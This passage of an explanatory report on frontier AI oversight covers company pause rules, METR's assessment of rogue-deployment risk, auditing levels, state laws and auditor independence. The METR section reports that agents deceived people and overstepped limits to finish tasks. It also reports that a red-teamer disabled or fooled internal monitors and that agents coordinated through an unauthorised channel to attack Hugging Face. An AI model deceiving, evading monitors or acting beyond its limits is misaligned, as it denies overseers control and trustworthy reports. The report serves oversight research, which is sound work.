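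The existing rules mostly require reassessment when the model changes. Google DeepMind reassesses a new version if it is materially more capable in a way that could undermine the earlier justification. Anthropic publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. OpenAI's rules also cover significant changes in how people can use an existing model. If Anthropic changes a safeguard it has described in a risk report, it has to report noteworthy differences, but it can generally wait for the next report, which may be up to six months away. More importantly, people can't report a change they don't know about, so an automatic alert would add something to a written duty to report.

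OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes a model that failed during limited internal use in ways that pre-deployment tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access to the model and developed new tests from those failures. Evidence from the system in use therefore changed both a decision and the later tests of a component.

A larger pause followed in August, when OpenAI had preliminary evidence that Astra, an unreleased model, might have reached the Critical level of cybersecurity capability, the highest in its framework. OpenAI had written in the framework that it expected to update it before any model reached that level. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company suspended reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for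 release. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that this was the first time OpenAI had paused any aspect of AI development over safety concerns.

OpenAI also introduced a rule for urgent warnings. When a monitor detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity. Pausing is therefore the default when the evidence is unclear, and nobody has to persuade a manager first. The monitoring requires additional computing power equal to about a fifth of what the monitored models use to run.

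A release decision is harder to govern this way because the evidence takes longer to interpret and much more money is at stake. OpenAI determined on 7 August that Astra might have Critical capability and, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), released it with stronger protections on 3 September, 27 days later. The pause shows that OpenAI's management was willing to accept a delay, but not whether the Safety Advisory Group could have obtained a longer one over management's objection.

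## External auditors and legal duties

Risk officers, safety committees and internal auditors work for the company whose risks they judge. Governments and AI companies are now asking outsiders to check those judgements. In July 2026 Illinois became the first American state to require annual independent audits of large frontier AI developers, and six companies have promised the White House they will hire outside auditors by 31 December. How much these auditors can learn about system-level risk depends on what the companies let them see and what question they must answer.

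### Testing a model and auditing an organisation

An outside tester typically receives a model shortly before its release, gives it tasks and reports how it performed. SecureBio, a non-profit that evaluates models' abilities in biology, tested OpenAI's Astra in this way. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days, but SecureBio got four. Under AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20.

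More time would have improved SecureBio's evidence about the model, but it would not have shown whether OpenAI's monitoring was running, which staff could use the model without safeguards, or who would read a worrying result. An auditor of the organisation has to ask those questions too.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines a frontier AI audit as one in which outsiders rigorously verify a developer's safety and security claims and evaluate its systems and practices against relevant standards. Auditors would need secure access to information the developer does not publish. The audits would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the AI, information security, and social effects such as addiction to AI.

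An "abstraction error" is the mistake of examining one part of a system in isolation and treating the result as a verdict on the whole. Testers who probed Anthropic's biological classifiers in 2025 could have done excellent work and still made this error, because the classifiers were switched off on contractors' platforms.

### METR's assessment of four companies

METR tried a company-wide approach in early 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited written reasoning. They also supplied unpublished information about how they used and monitored AI agents internally. METR wrote a private report for each company. After the companies approved which non-public details METR could disclose, it published its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* in May 2026.

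METR asked whether the agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs autonomously without human knowledge or permission. It divided the question into means, motive and opportunity, and its *Progress Report* (2026) describes the evidence for each.

| Question | Main evidence | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Means: what could the agents do? | Six benchmarks, eight open-ended challenges and information about the companies' own use of agents | They completed some software projects that take experts days or weeks, but were significantly weaker at strategy, stealth and anticipating opponents |
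| Motive: would they try something harmful? | Incidents from public reports, private disclosures and METR's own tests, as well as the incentives that training creates | On hard tasks they routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish or seem to finish, but METR knew of no egregious attempt to gain long-term power outside artificial scenarios |
| Opportunity: could an attempt succeed? | Details of the models' design and monitoring, and a red-team exercise inside Anthropic | Monitors caught many harmful actions, but their quality varied and an attacker could disable or fool them |

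METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment. But they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept one going if the company made shutting it down a high priority. METR expected this to change substantially within months and tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026.

METR's red-team exercise at Anthropic connects a test of the monitors to a system-level judgement. A METR researcher spent several weeks inside the company acting as a misbehaving AI, and disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. Taken alone, this result suggests that the monitoring was weak, but METR judged that current models would find the monitors very hard to defeat. The researcher had planned the attacks in private notes, whereas a model would have had to do much of that planning in written reasoning that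 monitors can read. If the monitors had read the researcher's notes, they would have caught the attacks almost immediately.

That inference depends on the assumption that models need to write down their reasoning on hard tasks. METR's evidence for this came from the companies' descriptions of their models' design and from tests in which models had to work without written reasoning. A new model design could make the assumption false even if the monitors stayed the same. METR and Redwood Research later found gaps in what OpenAI's internal monitoring covered, and OpenAI has since extended the monitoring.

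### What the assessment left out

METR limited the pilot to misaligned agents inside the companies, so its conclusion does not cover customers or contractors who misuse a model. Anthropic's biological classifiers were off on its contractors' platforms throughout the assessment (16 February to 16 March), but that failure was outside the pilot's scope.

The companies also could not tell METR what they did not know. Anthropic did not discover the January break-in by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 until August, three months after METR published.

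The companies also kept considerable control. Any company could have left the pilot without public notice until it approved the use of its information. Companies could redact or anonymise details about themselves, and METR noted redactions only when it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions. METR also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, so readers cannot tell whose monitoring was weakest.

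The companies had no right to approve the final report, and METR describes this as an improvement on some earlier arrangements. They saw a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits after reading their comments. METR stands by its conclusions but acknowledges that it did not design the pilot to provide robust accountability.

In July OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. According to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*, the agents found an unauthorised way to communicate with one another, and hundreds eventually joined the attack, which lasted several days. The incident makes METR's warning about the following months look reasonable, but it is an imperfect test of the forecast because the agents started out in an exercise that OpenAI had set up.

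### Four levels of assurance

Two audits can reach the same conclusion from very different amounts of evidence. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers can tell how much confidence an audit justifies.

| Level | What the auditors can see and rely on | What they can conclude | Is it possible now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Largely information from the company | Mainly whether claims about a particular system hold | Yes, it matches the best current practice |
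| AAL-2 | More non-public information, with less reliance on the company's statements | A fuller view of risks across the company | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | Enough to take fewer assumptions for granted across systems and organisational processes | Greater confidence about the company as a whole | Not yet |
| AAL-4 | Enough to detect significant deception by the company | That the company has not deceived the auditors in any way that matters to the findings | Not yet |

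Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a starting point for all frontier AI. They consider the top two levels neither technically nor organisationally feasible yet, and want companies and governments to fund research and trials that would make them feasible.

METR's pilot resembles AAL-2 in its access to unpublished information and its focus on whole companies. But METR still relied on the companies for much of what it knew, and the pilot covered only one kind of risk. No auditor has reached the level needed to rule out serious deception. Being unable to rule out deception matters less when a company is honestly mistaken, and Anthropic's two failures in 2026 came from mistakes that an AAL-2 auditor could have found without suspecting anyone of lying.

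An audit can also go out of date within days or weeks. Brundage and colleagues want each finding to list the assumptions it depends on and to expire automatically when one of them fails. Auditors would examine governance periodically, investigate after major releases and serious incidents, and use software to watch for changes in settings. This would extend the register of assumptions to people outside the company.

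### What the laws, code and accord require

The main rules differ in what they require of the companies and in who checks. This is how they stood in early December 2026.

| Rule | Status | Evidence about models and safeguards | Judgement of system-level risk | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | In place, but companies choose whether to sign | Model evaluations | Assess systemic risks and leave a safety margin | Independent assessment in some situations |
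| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Disclose how the company tests and safeguards its models | Publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk | No audit |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Similar to California | Similar to California | No audit |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Report on new or substantially changed models before deploying them | Assess catastrophic risk, including from internal use | Annual audit from 2028 |
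| White House accord | Voluntary, signed on 29 September 2026 | Monitor models' capabilities and alignment | A board committee oversees the controls and the repair of faults | Auditor or evaluator checks whether the controls work |

NPR reports that the EU's AI Act recommends outside evaluators but does not require them. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) reports that the code specifies situations where companies must use them. Both can be right, because a company that does not sign the code may show in other ways that it complies with the Act.

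California lets companies design their own risk management and requires them to disclose it. The Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, calls this approach "trust but verify" (*Trust but Verify*, 2026). Verification is still weak. The law firm Akerman pointed out in June that neither California nor New York had a clear way to check whether a developer follows its own framework.

Illinois's SB 315 adds a requirement that independent auditors examine each year whether large developers comply. Developers must also send the state's emergency management agency regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, according to Illinois Senate GOP's *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026). The summaries are valuable because a law that applied only to released products would not cover the agents METR studied. But the audits do not start until 1 January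 2028, and companies will probably release several more major models before then.

The states also set different deadlines for reporting critical safety incidents. California allows 15 days, while Illinois allows 72 hours, or 24 hours if people face an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York will also allow 72 hours, as The Paypers reported in *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). A shorter deadline helps only if the company has noticed the incident, and Anthropic took about seven months to find the January incident.

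In September California passed two laws about AI auditors. According to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026), the state will open a register of AI auditors in 2027. From 2029, only registered auditors may audit compliance with the state's AI laws. Auditors may not review their own earlier work or assign anyone who was responsible for the subject of the audit at the audited company in the past 12 months. A second, voluntary scheme will give expert organisations a government credential. Neither law requires a developer to commission an audit, though having had one may help a company sued over harm from its AI.

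Under the voluntary White House accord, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor and an independent board committee. This is much like the three lines model with an outside auditor added. On 3 December they set a deadline of the end of the month for each company to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. They also set a deadline of 31 January 2027 for minimum standards for those controls, and aim to have held their first board committee meetings to review compliance by then.

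*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) notes that the companies set no date for the auditors to finish their work. The National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* notes that the accord also has no rules on auditors' qualifications, independence or methods, and no requirement to publish their findings. A company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract with an auditor, even if the auditor then sees very little.

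### Paying the auditor and controlling access

Koivula and Tlaie compare AI auditors with Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing it, and ignored signs of fraud. Research on financial auditing shows that such incentives systematically bias auditors' findings in favour of management.

AI companies already have similar arrangements. In September Anthropic appointed the consulting firm Accenture as its first "embedded" evaluator, with access comparable to an employee's. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic pays Accenture directly for the work, and the two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies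 they assess. The arrangement may still yield good evidence, because employee-level access would have helped with most of the gaps in METR's pilot, but the business ties give readers more reason to ask what Accenture left out.

An evaluator that refuses payment can still lack full independence. METR takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, but it depends on them for access to unreleased models and free use of their products. It also discloses that some of its staff have close personal relationships with people at AI companies. In its pilot, METR sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant to its conclusions. One of its staff told a California Senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the companies, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI,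 Anthropic releases*. Despite this pressure, METR has written critical reviews of Anthropic's risk reports.

There are several proposed remedies:

- A panel advising California's governor suggested in November that the state consider assigning auditors to companies, so that a critical auditor would not lose the next contract.
- Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose financial ties, use standard contracts and wait before moving between auditing and industry. They also want a body with the power to withdraw an auditor's accreditation, like the one that oversees financial auditors in the United States.
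- Koivula and Tlaie look to Germany's TÜV inspection bodies, which grew out of an association that business owners founded to inspect and insure steam boilers after a fatal explosion in 1865.

Having the state assign auditors most directly addresses their fear of losing work, provided that the law also guarantees access. If a company could still decide what its assigned auditor sees, the auditor would have the same reason to stay on good terms with it. The boiler association had a different incentive, because it could have to pay a claim if an inspector missed a fault. That incentive would be harder to copy for AI, because an insurer might be unable to pay for a catastrophe and has no record of past catastrophes to base a price on.

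### Too few qualified people

Only a few dozen organisations in the world evaluate frontier AI, according to the head of one non-profit quoted by NPR. METR has struggled to hire enough researchers even though it has the money. All six companies in the accord now need auditors within the same month, and Illinois will create more demand in 2028.

Strict independence rules make the shortage worse. Robin Bloomfield, who co-wrote several of the assurance papers discussed earlier, told NPR that people with enough expertise will probably have had some contact with the companies. A long waiting period between jobs would exclude some of the best candidates. California's 12-month rule is a reasonable compromise because it applies only to people who were responsible for the subject of the audit, so others from the same company can take part.

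Brundage and colleagues suggest that small specialist organisations work together on an audit, and that auditors automate whatever they can. Universities and government agencies could also contribute. Ordinary security auditors can do much of the work on the system around a model, so the shortage of auditors is most serious for questions such as whether the model is hiding an ability. More auditors would not be enough, because the methods for answering such questions are also inadequate. Alex Mallen, a researcher at Redwood Research, told NPR that it is very difficult to make test results informative about settings that were not tested.

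### Secret findings

Keeping some findings private protects the safeguards, but it can mislead the public. Suppose ten companies enter an assessment like METR's and three have serious weaknesses. If two of those three leave without public notice, the published report could be accurate in every sentence and still show one weak company in eight instead of three in ten.

Brundage and colleagues propose giving the full report to the company's board and executives, and in some cases to regulators, while the public gets a summary or redacted version. California's November proposals would require auditors to give state regulators their unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. Someone outside the company could then act on the findings, though the public could not check them. A rule against withdrawing from an assessment without announcing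 it would burden companies even less, because they can announce a withdrawal without revealing any technical detail.

Auditors also need employees to speak freely. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees in the autumn for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Either way, other staff may become more cautious about talking to evaluators. The California panel proposed extending whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees, who might know about problems like the one on Anthropic's contractor platforms.

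### When compliance is mistaken for low risk

The Illinois auditors will check whether a company has done what the law and its own framework require. This is useful when the company has made a specific, testable claim. For example, if a company stated in its framework that classifiers screened all traffic except that of listed customers, an auditor could show the claim was false if it were.

A compliance audit is much less useful when the framework it checks against is weak. A company could even improve its compliance record by promising less. In the earlier invented example, the classifier passed its 95% test but stopped only 60% of the requests that users had spread over several messages. A compliance auditor would correctly report that the company had followed its rule, while an auditor judging the risk would ask how quickly attackers would discover the weakness.

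Brundage and colleagues recognise that auditing could become a "checkbox exercise". They want auditors to choose their own measures and to compare a company with the best practice in its industry as well as with its own policies. The industry comparison would expose a framework that was weaker than its competitors' but would miss a weakness they all shared. Auditors would still need a model of how harm could occur, like the one METR had for rogue deployments.

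METR's pilot addressed the risk directly, but the companies took part voluntarily and could leave. The Illinois law makes audits mandatory for the developers it covers, but those audits address a narrower question. California's November proposals would partly combine the two approaches. The state would set minimum safety and security standards, and licensed organisations would turn them into tests and assess companies continuously, with sufficient access to their models. The proposals need legislation, and California's lawmakers return on 7 December.
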